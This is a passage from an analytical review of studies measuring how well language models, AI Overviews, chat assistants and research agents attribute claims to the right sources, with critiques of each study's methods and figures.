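| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
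| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

On single-source questions, every model with more than 3 billion parameters scored above 95. Each of these questions has one right passage, so GPT-5-Mini's 99.6 on RepliQA means it failed to cite that passage for only 0.4% of its correct answers. Misattribution is rare in this setting, except among very small models.

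All the models did worse when they had to combine passages. They usually cited the passage that contained the answer and were more likely to leave out earlier passages in the chain, such as the one that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. On NeoQA, most models did better on calculations than on chains. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a passage that states the answer outright draws attention away from the others.

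Most models cited too few passages on MuSiQue questions, as well as some wrong ones, so GPT-5.2's score of 87.0 doesn't mean that it misattributed 13% of its correct answers. A search tool given the question and the correct answer found 70.4% of the needed passages on MuSiQue, scoring higher than 13 of the 18 models.

On MuSiQue, models cited better when they had probably seen the facts in training. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected the opposite, since the models could then answer without reading the passages. On the single-source datasets, the effect varied by model.

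### Why GPT-5.2 looks so different in the two tests

Several differences between CiteControl and CiteVQA all push GPT-5.2's score in the same direction:

- **The choice is smaller.** CiteControl offers 20 passages. When Liu and colleagues divided CiteVQA's PDFs into blocks, the median document had 388.
- **The citation is easier to write.** In CiteControl, the passage number is already in the model's input and the model only has to repeat it. Coordinates aren't printed anywhere on the page.
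- **The material is plainer.** CiteControl's passages are text, mostly under 100 words outside NeoQA. Nearly 30% of CiteVQA's crucial elements are tables, images or equations.
- **The scoring is more forgiving.** Filtered recall leaves out wrong answers and gives partial credit. SAA counts wrong answers as failures, and GPT-5.2's answer score on CiteVQA was only 71.5.

CiteControl is therefore more relevant to a chatbot that cites numbered snippets, while CiteVQA is more relevant to a tool that highlights part of a contract. CiteControl's near-perfect scores may not apply to a chatbot whose snippets are long, repetitive or contradictory.

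### Relayed reports presented as first-hand

A model can cite a page that supports its claim and still misrepresent where the claim came from. Suppose a witness tells Ana what happened, Ana tells Ben, and Ben tells Carla. Ana has a first-hand report, but it is hearsay by the time it reaches Carla. A model that treats Ben as a first-hand source describes the event correctly but misstates where the account came from.

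In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models chains like this, with up to six steps, and asked how each person came to know the fact. They described the same chains both as shuffled sentences and as an explicit list of who told whom. The table shows how many of 60 relayed reports each model labeled as first-hand.

| Model | Shuffled sentences | Explicit list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44 | 41 |
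| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

The other two models, both from the Qwen family, made only the opposite mistake: they called first-hand reports hearsay. The newer and larger models had no trouble, so this is mainly a weakness of older and cheaper ones. These are still worth testing because developers often use cheap models for the intermediate steps of a research system. Spelling out the chain helped GPT-4.1 and Haiku but made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini worse, and the experiment doesn't show why.

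Results like these depend heavily on how the labels are worded. An early version of the prompt defined "told" as hearing something from a specific named person. Carla heard it from Ben, so she was "told" by that definition, and the models' apparent errors were correct. Jiao and colleagues found this when they audited their labels, and they rewrote the definition.

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether models consider where a claim came from when they answer a question. Each of 100 scenarios has five web pages that repeat a claim about something fictional, such as the founding of a town called Veramoor in 1204. All five pages trace back to one weak source, for example a forum post whose author admits to guessing. If a model presented the claim as established fact, they counted it as "laundering". An ordinary support test would miss this, because the pages do contain the claim.

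GPT-4o-mini laundered 96% of the claims, GPT-4.1 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. The rate was 5% for o3, 2% for Haiku, and zero for GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Opus. These five models accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that rested on independent records, so general caution doesn't explain their low rates. When the six models with the highest rates called a claim established, they usually cited agreement among several sources, counting repetitions of one guess as separate evidence.

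Two of the Claude models had different results on a harder version of the test. Jiao and colleagues wrote all the pages in the same neutral style, so that no page contained an admission of guessing, and varied only which pages cited which. The table shows how many of 100 claims each model called established.

| Model | Pages share one origin | Pages have two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
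| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the citation links. Sonnet and Haiku had done well earlier because the original page was easy to recognize. Real pages that start a rumor seldom are, so this version is probably closer to conditions on the web. However, the links between real pages are also harder to see than they were here.

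A system can also lose track of a claim's origin between steps. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized the weak or circular sourcing in 97 of the 100 original scenarios. But its written summaries of the pages often kept the claim and left out the warning about its source. When it had to answer from its summaries alone, it described 76 of the 100 claims as established.

### Naming the source in a news article

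Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested whether models can work out who said what in news articles. They gave 43 published articles to 13 models and asked them to find every statement the reporter had taken from a source, then record the source's name, title and type. The answer key was 645 such statements marked by trained students. In a check on 100 of them, two students agreed almost perfectly about the sources' names.

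Finding the statements was the harder part. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 83.7% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 61.8%. In the examples Vincent and colleagues print, models handled quotations with "said" and figures with "according to" but missed less obvious cases. Three models missed the sentence "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests", which has no quotation marks and no named speaker. Two of the three also missed an indirect statement introduced by "stressed".

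The models named the right source 80% to 90% of the time. These scores must leave out the statements that a model missed, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.9% but found only 61.8% of all statements. Multiplying the two figures suggests that it found and correctly attributed about 54% of all statements. The same calculation gives about 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models may credit the wrong person for fewer of the statements they find than the 10% to 20% counted as errors. A program compared the names by spelling, so it would probably count a blank as an error, or "Diaz" where the key has "Quinn Diaz". Only a hand count of the mismatches would show how many credit someone else. The models are also old by now (the newest was GPT-5), and Vincent and colleagues ran the tests with reasoning switched off.

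The task is also easier in one respect than answering a reader's question, because the model only has to label statements in the article, not rewrite them. ChatGPT, for example, made its mistake about who praised the minerals deal when composing an answer.

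## Results for AI search and research assistants

An AI search tool picks its own pages from the web, so evaluators can't list the right sources in advance. They have to open whatever the tool cited and compare it with the answer. Most of the large studies report how often a cited page fails to support a claim but not whether the claim is true, so their failure counts combine misattributions with errors of content.

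Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews and *Hallucination-Free?*, the 2024 study of legal research tools, both graded content and attribution on the same answers and combined the grades. The EBU and BBC also graded both but published separate totals, which give only a range for how often correct content had the wrong source. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave AI tools genuine passages from news articles and asked for the source of each passage, so only the attribution could be wrong.

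### AI Overviews on hard questions

At the request of The New York Times, Oumi entered SimpleQA's questions into Google and recorded the text and links of each AI Overview. If Google showed no overview, the software waited and tried again. Webb reports 1,609 gradable answers from early 2026, when Gemini 3 generated the overviews.

| Outcome | Overviews | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
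| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The joint score was therefore 39%, and 57% of the 1,472 correct overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The rate per claim was lower. About 33% of all 4,876 claims lacked support, as did about 32% of the claims in correct overviews.

The 57% measures how often a reader couldn't confirm everything in a correct overview, which isn't quite a conditional misattribution rate. The correctness grade covers only the question asked, while the support grade covers every claim in the overview. Suppose an overview correctly names Michio Sugeno as the winner of an award, cites a page that confirms it, and adds a birth year that no source gives. Oumi would count it among the 842 whether the overview had misattributed a correct birth year or given a wrong one that the correctness grade missed. The figures don't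 separate these cases from overviews whose main answer lacked support.

Oumi also treated only the linked passage as the source, not the whole page. It kept only the AI Overviews whose links all led to particular passages, and gave its judge those passages with the page titles and addresses. A claim confirmed elsewhere on the page would therefore count as unsupported, although a reader who followed the link could find the confirmation. The Star described the failures as websites that didn't completely support the answers, but Oumi hadn't tested whole websites. A test on full pages would probably give a lower failure rate. Webb concedes that Google's model may have used other text from the cited pages, or sources it didn't show, so the study can't establish what the model relied on.

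HallOumi++, the judge, sorts claims under labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", but Webb doesn't explain which of these counted as unsupported. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because HallOumi++ is its unreleased model and Webb's post advertises a platform on which customers can build similar ones. Oumi's own staff did the hand check of 25 overviews. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but repeating the study independently would be more useful than grading a larger sample with the same judge.

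### Did Gemini 3 make the citations worse?

Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 was writing the overviews. Oumi could compare the two rounds on 158 questions.

| Share of all 158 overviews | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Press reports used the wrong denominator for two of these figures. The Star reported that 37% of *correct* answers were "ungrounded" in October and 56% in February, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (2026) repeated this. In Webb's chart, those percentages are shares of all the overviews. Among the correct overviews, about 42% were ungrounded in October and 60% in February.

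Either way, the rate rose by 18 or 19 points. If the two rounds were separate samples, the margin of error on a 19-point change would be about 11 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise. The gain in accuracy on these questions, from 89% to 94%, is small enough that it could be chance. The comparison also can't show that the new model caused the rise in unsupported claims. Google may have changed its search system in the months between the rounds, and The Star notes that the same search can produce a different overview seconds later.

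### Google's objections

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". One objection was that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own cleaned-up version. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two versions.

That reply concerns accuracy. The objection matters even less for the citations, because an error in the answer key can change an overview's grade from "correct" to "incorrect" but doesn't affect whether the linked passages support the claims.

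Adriance's other objection, that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for, is stronger. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Pages that confirm obscure facts are harder to find, so Oumi's rates may be well above those for everyday searches.

### AI Overviews on popular searches

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. About half of the searches were on sports, and 7,583 of the total produced an overview. A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into individual claims, compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, and gave it one of five labels.

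| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up 11.0% of claims. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, so this isn't a misattribution rate. According to one overview, tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. The cited pages named the festival's own site and StubHub but not AXS. If the statement was true, it was misattributed. A contradicted claim can also be true, for instance when the cited page is out of date.

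Some of the 11% are probably not failures, because the software didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. About 60% of the claims labeled Incorrect or Omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those unread pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to 5.3%.

That floor is probably too low. Under the study's definitions, a claim is Ambiguous if one cited page supports it and another contradicts it, and Ambiguous claims still count as failures. An unread page could therefore turn only Omitted claims into passes, and removing only those leaves about 6.7%. Weather searches also inflate the rate. An overview might give the current temperature correctly, but the page could show a different one by the time the software saved it. Only 48% of claims in the Climate category passed, compared with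 95% in Health.

The study may also have missed some failures. To validate the judge, two people checked 20 claims under each label. They agreed with all 60 labels in the three failing categories, so the flagged failures are probably real. They found two of the 40 passing labels too generous, but 40 claims is a small sample for categories that contain 89% of the data. If one in 20 Clear claims were actually unsupported, the overall failure rate would rise by about 4 percentage points.

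The test also doesn't check whether each claim is attached to the right link. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the median overview cited eight pages. A claim attached to the wrong link could therefore pass, even though a reader who clicked that link wouldn't find the evidence.

At first sight the two studies of AI Overviews disagree, with 33% of claims unsupported in one and 11% in the other. Several differences point the same way:

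- Oumi's questions were chosen for difficulty.
- Its judge saw only passages, while Xu and colleagues' judge saw whole pages.
- Webb describes checking each sentence, while Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts. A sentence with four facts can fail because of one.

In Xu and colleagues' study, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, about the same as the 57% of correct overviews in Oumi's study. But Xu and colleagues found about 13 claims per overview, compared with three in Oumi's study, so each overview had more chances to include an unsupported one. The similar percentages are therefore a coincidence and don't confirm either result.

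### News questions

The EBU and BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions that audiences had asked. They found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and significant sourcing problems in 31%.

The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Their rates of significant sourcing problems differed far more, at 15% for Copilot and Perplexity, 24% for ChatGPT and 72% for Gemini.

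The published totals imply that between 11% and 25% of answers were accurate but badly sourced. The lower limit is the difference between the 31% with a sourcing problem and the 20% with an accuracy problem. The upper limit is the 45% with a significant problem of any kind minus the 20% with an accuracy problem. Among the answers without a significant accuracy problem, between 14% and 31% were therefore badly sourced. The same calculation for Gemini gives 64% to 71%.

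These ranges cover more than misattribution, because the journalists also counted missing sources as sourcing problems. Some 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, though many did name a source. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, such as attributing statements to a broadcaster while linking to someone else or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited "CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC.

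The wording of the questions may have encouraged Gemini's sourcing errors. Each question began with an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini claimed to do so without finding the broadcaster's pages. Gemini's rate of sourcing errors could be lower on questions without that instruction.

The sourcing total also leaves out some misattributions. The journalists graded direct quotes, including whether the answer named the right speaker, under accuracy rather than sourcing, so they counted crediting Zelensky with Svyrydenko's words as an accuracy problem. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them, including invented and altered wording.

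The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison between the two rounds on the BBC's own questions. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The samples were small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and all the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second round, are now old.

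### Finding the article behind a quotation

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a Tow Center study published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of text they were given. Researchers took passages from ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, choosing passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. They gave each passage to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

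The researchers graded whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and URL. Across the 1,600 queries, more than 60% of the responses were wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signaled doubt in only 15 responses. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

Many of Grok 3's failures came from its links, 154 of which led to error pages, sometimes after it had identified the article correctly. A reader with the right headline and publisher could still find the article by searching, which isn't true when the tool names the wrong publisher.

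The test concerned origination, as the tools' handling of copies shows most clearly. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's republished copy of a USA Today article. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages, so the copy may have been the only version ChatGPT could reach. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions for three of ten Texas Tribune passages, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. Such links pass the support test but send the visitor, and some of the credit, to another company.

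The 60% figure is for identifying who published a pasted passage, not for ordinary answers. People seldom ask for this, and a tool that fails at it may still cite its own search results correctly. The researchers ran each query once and acknowledged that a repeat would probably give different outputs. The tools they tested, including Grok 2 and an early version of Grok 3, are long out of date.

### Ten models on expert questions

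The largest collection of citations is CiteTrace, the dataset behind *Verified Misguidance* (2026). Ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, answered 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from medicine to bicycle repair. After dropping pages that the software couldn't read and citations unfit for grading, the researchers had 761,495 citations left.

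According to the paper's summary, 30.6% of these citations "distort their sources". That description is misleading. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded support from 5 down to 1:

- **5:** the source supports every claim.
- **4:** the answer leaves out a crucial qualifier.
- **3:** the answer reverses the source, or turns a cautious statement into a certain one.
- **2:** the source is only loosely related to the claim.
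- **1:** the source supports none of the claims.

Only grades 1 and 2 count toward the 30.6%, and grade 1 alone accounts for 24.5% of citations. An answer that said the opposite of its source would get a 3 and pass, so the rate measures how often the cited page lacked the claim and leaves out most of what people would call distortion.

The study didn't check whether the claims were true. According to the paper, a claim in a failing citation "need not be false". The study came closest to holding the content constant in one question about vitamin A in fish oil, where all ten models reached the same conclusion. The Claude models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations passed. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed.

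The study graded authority separately, and 27.1% of citations came from a kind of publication that the researchers rated unsuitable for the subject. These failures were largely separate from failures of support, so the two rates can't be added together or treated as measures of the same fault. GPT-5, for example, had one of the highest rates of unsupported citations (42.3%) but a low rate of unsuitable sources (8.0%). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of unsupported citations (12.3%), but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources.

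Claude's low rates of unsupported citations may result from how the researchers measured them. Each company's software returns citations in a different format, and the researchers had to extract the sentence of the answer that each citation was meant to support. For Claude, the paper lists a field called "cited_text". But Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes that field as up to 150 characters of text from the cited web page. If the researchers used the field as described, the judge was comparing each page with an extract from the same page, which should nearly always count as supported.

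This would affect the overall results as well as Claude's scores. The two Claude models supplied about 22% of the citations, and without them the overall rate of unsupported citations would be about 36%. It would also weaken the paper's claim that models that represent their sources faithfully tend to choose unsuitable ones, for which Claude is the main example, and its finding that differences between companies explain 88% of the variation in support.

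The paper's most alarming figure, that up to 96% of users see a misleading citation, is the share of the worst model's answers that had at least one such citation. A citation counts as misleading if it fails on support, on suitability, or on whether the page's purpose fits the question. The rate per answer can be much higher than the rate per citation. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations lacked support, but it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, so 62.9% of its answers contained at least one unsupported citation.

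The dataset also leaves out the 37% of citations whose pages the software couldn't read, most often because sites blocked it or the page was a PDF. Forums were the hardest to read. The researchers argue that their rates are therefore underestimates, since forums are often unsuitable sources. That is plausible for the rate of unsuitable sources, but it doesn't follow that forum pages also support fewer of the claims they are cited for.

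### Research agents

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim. They call the last test "Fact Check" and describe its results as "factual accuracy", but the judge only compared the claim with the cited page and didn't check whether the claim was true.

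| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the links worked, and most led to a page on the right topic, but 23% to 61% of these models' citations didn't support the claim. The newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

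The way the software matched sentences to links may have inflated the number of failures. When a passage had one citation at the end, the software applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it. Writers often mean a citation to cover only the last sentence, and an agent's opening remarks may need no source. The software also judged each link separately, so if a sentence drew on two pages and neither supported it alone, both links would fail.

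Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 research questions, but they may have tested each model on only 30. The share of questions for which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, which fits 30 questions but not 130. If so, Pixtral Large, an open model that succeeded on 16.7%, would have produced five usable reports.

A further experiment varied how many times GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42%. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. More research therefore does not necessarily mean better citations. But if deeper searches also led the agents to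 write longer passages between citations, the sentence-matching rule would account for some of the fall.

### Earlier results in medicine and law

Studies in these two fields came earlier and tested systems that are now old. SourceCheckup, an automated method that Wu, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, checked whether the references in medical answers supported the answers' statements. *Verified Misguidance* reports that up to 90% of the answers lacked full support. The count is strict, since one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. Like the studies of CiteTrace and research agents, it measures support and doesn't show how many of the unsupported statements were true.

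*Hallucination-Free?* graded both the content of answers and their sources. It reported that the legal research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. These rates combine incorrect answers with "misgrounded" ones, which state the law correctly but cite the wrong source, so the misgrounded share can't be higher than these rates and was probably much lower.

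### The published rates compared

The rates below are failure rates. Only the Oumi row for correct overviews is limited to answers with the right content, and even in those answers the unsupported claim may be a minor detail that is false.

| Study | Unit | Denominator | Source test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi (Webb) | Answer | 1,472 correct overviews | Linked passages support every claim | 57% |
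| Oumi (Webb) | Claim | 4,876 claims, true or false | Linked passages support the claim | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | 98,020 claims, truth unchecked | Any cited page supports the claim | 11.0% |
| EBU and BBC | Answer | 2,709 answers, accurate or not | Support, with missing sources counted as failures | 31% |
| Tow Center (Columbia Journalism Review) | Response | 1,600 queries with genuine passages | Right article, publisher and address | Over 60% |
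| CiteTrace (*Verified Misguidance*) | Citation | 761,495 citations, truth unchecked | Cited page supports the claim | 30.6% |
| CiteTrace (*Verified Misguidance*) | Citation | The same citations | Type of publication suits the subject | 27.1% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claim and its link | Citations in each model's reports, truth unchecked | Cited page supports the claim | 23%–61% for the models listed above |
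| SourceCheckup | Answer | Medical answers, truth unchecked | References support every statement | Up to 90% |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Answer | All queries | Incorrect content, or a source that doesn't apply | 17%–33% |

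## Results when the model names a source from memory

A model that answers from memory has to recall both the content and its source. Its answers are also harder to evaluate, because the source could be anything in the training data, which few outsiders can inspect. Most studies therefore test whether the model can name where the content originated, rather than which source it relied on, by asking who said certain words or which paper reported a finding.

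Supplying documents doesn't remove the problem, because a model may still answer from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this by replacing a fact in every supplied passage, so that a model could give the original fact only from memory. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers that gave the original fact.

### Who said it?

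An evaluator can test attribution alone by supplying the content and asking only for its source, as TruthfulQA does in a few questions about misquotations. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, did this on a much larger scale with AttriBench, a benchmark that draws on a collection of 500,000 quotations. One of its two datasets has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, with equal numbers from Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 authors, with equal numbers from Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

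Eleven models received each quotation with two prompts. The direct prompt asked for the author. The indirect prompt asked for a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written, so the model had to decide whether to mention the author. Answers could be no longer than one sentence.

With the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of quotations in the first dataset and 22.6% in the second. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored about the same. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored below 2%.

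A low score could mean that a model named the wrong person or that it named no one. Berman and colleagues report how often the answers named no one for each group of authors. The groups are equal in size, so averaging those figures gives the split for the whole dataset. The table shows this split for two models on the first dataset.

| Model | Prompt | Right author | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
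| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 26.7% | 60.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect | 13.0% | 29.2% | 57.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Direct | 22.5% | 66.5% | 11.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Indirect | 16.4% | 49.2% | 34.4% |

When asked directly, GPT-5.1 usually guessed. It named someone for 87% of the quotations, and 69% of those names were wrong. Claude 4.6 Sonnet also usually guessed, giving a wrong name for about 59% of quotations and no name for 16%.

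These scores measure quick recall, because Berman and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could and set GPT-OSS-120B to its lowest reasoning level. A model that can compare several candidates before it answers would probably do better, and one that can search the web almost certainly would. The models tested are no longer the newest. There is no human score for comparison, though few people could name the author of a random sentence by a moderately well-known writer.

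The models can name a speaker but have difficulty recalling one from memory. When the prompt included the quotation with its author's name, they answered the direct question almost perfectly. Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, gave Llama 3 8B, a small model, the chapters of a novel published after its training data ended, along with a list of the characters. The model named the right speaker for about 98% of the quotations.

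Some of the names counted as wrong could be right, because collections of quotations often credit the wrong person. Berman and colleagues dropped any quotation that the collection listed under more than one author, then checked 200 of the rest by hand and found two errors. Given the sample size, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%, which is still far too low to explain a 60% rate of wrong names. However, they don't say what they checked the quotations against. If they used other websites, they would have missed popular misattributions, which would appear there too.

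### When the model leaves the author out

With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 named no one for 58% of the quotations. Berman and colleagues call this "suppression", though they don't claim that a summary must always name the author. Suppression deprives the author of recognition, but it isn't misattribution, since the model credits nobody.

The names the models gave without being asked were no more accurate than the names they gave on request. When GPT-5.1 named someone, it was right 31% of the time with either prompt, and Kimi-K2.5 was right 25% of the time. These figures give no sign that the models left out names they were likely to get wrong, since doing so would have made the remaining names more accurate. The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, because the software counted any name that looked like an author's, and a summary of a quotation's context may mention other people.

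The word "suppression" also suggests that the model can identify the author but withholds the name. The paper's example fits: GPT-5.1 identified the novelist Alice Walker when asked directly but left her out of its summary. To test this more widely, Berman and colleagues added the quotation and its author to the indirect prompt, along with four similar quotations. GPT-5.1 then failed to name the right author for only about 4% of quotations in the first dataset, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet for about 1%. Some other models still failed often, including Llama 4 Maverick at about 21%. So for the strongest models, most omissions probably come from failing to recall the name, although listing quotations with their authors also signals that authorship matters.

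### Fame, race and gender

Every model recognized famous authors more often than obscure ones, and the gap was largest for the best models. An overall score, such as the 27% here, therefore depends heavily on which authors the evaluator picks.

Fame would also distort any comparison between groups. In the original collection, White men had about three times as many Google results for their names as Black women. Berman and colleagues therefore matched each author in the smallest group with authors from the other groups who had a similar number of results, until the groups' averages were almost identical.

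Large differences between groups remained. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet identified White men about 10 percentage points more often than any other group in the first dataset. In the second dataset, nine of the 11 models identified White authors at least twice as often as Latino or Asian authors. The next table shows how often models named no one when given the indirect prompt.

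| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 54.4% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |

Averaged over all 11 models, the rate for White men was 10 points lower than for White women or Black men, and 15 points lower than for Black women. In the second dataset, the rate for White authors was 8 points lower than for Black authors and 10 points lower than for Latino and Asian authors.

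Supplying the author's name shrank these gaps but didn't always close them. GPT-5.1 showed almost no difference between the four groups in the first dataset. In the second, it failed to name 12.1% of Asian authors and 4.2% of White authors. Llama 4 Maverick failed to name 15.1% of White men and 25.6% of Black women. Unequal knowledge of the authors seems to explain much, but not all, of the difference in omissions.

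The reason for the unequal knowledge is less clear. Berman and colleagues tested whether White men's words appear next to their names more often online. They searched for the exact text of 3,188 quotations together with the author's name, and found similar numbers of results for all four groups. The gap could still come from paraphrased quotations, or from differences in the authors' fields and periods, which the matching didn't control. The measure of fame is also rough, because a search for a name counts everyone who shares it. The researchers also counted the names in Dolma, an open collection of training text. These counts agreed well with the search results but have the same weakness.

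### Which paper reported it?

Scientific papers offer a similar test, because removing the citation from a published sentence leaves a question with a known answer. For *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) collected 130 excerpts from machine learning papers, with each excerpt citing one other paper. One excerpt mentions a database of 10,297 papers from a particular conference, and the model has to name the paper that the database comes from.

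Without search, the best scores on CiteME were 18.5% for Claude 3 Opus, 7.6% for GPT-4o and 5.9% for Llama 3 70B. People found the right paper 69.7% of the time. These results are now old, and they were never a fair measure of memory. The people could search for the paper, while the models had to recall it. Press and colleagues had also removed 124 of the original 254 excerpts, nearly half, that GPT-4o could answer from memory in any of five attempts, so the low scores apply only to the harder excerpts that remained.

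Newer scores on this kind of task mostly come from systems that search. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reached 68.1% on CiteME's excerpts using DeepSeek-R1 and a search tool. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 299 passages from papers published in 2025, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, found the cited paper for 72.0% of them. Neither score measures what a model can recall unaided.

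The *CiteGuard* study also shows that a paper can be a good source even if it doesn't match the answer key. When GPT-4o ran the search, it chose the originally cited paper for 45.1% of excerpts. Human reviewers, who also accepted other papers with equal or stronger evidence, approved its choice for 62.9%. Those other papers would pass a support test, but not necessarily an origination test.

Models recall famous papers best, as they do famous authors. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) cites a study of 17 models and 549 computer science papers, in which papers the models recalled better tended to receive more citations later. The pattern holds even when models can search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models filled in the details of a reference correctly 92.7% of the time for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0%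 for papers published after the models' training ended.

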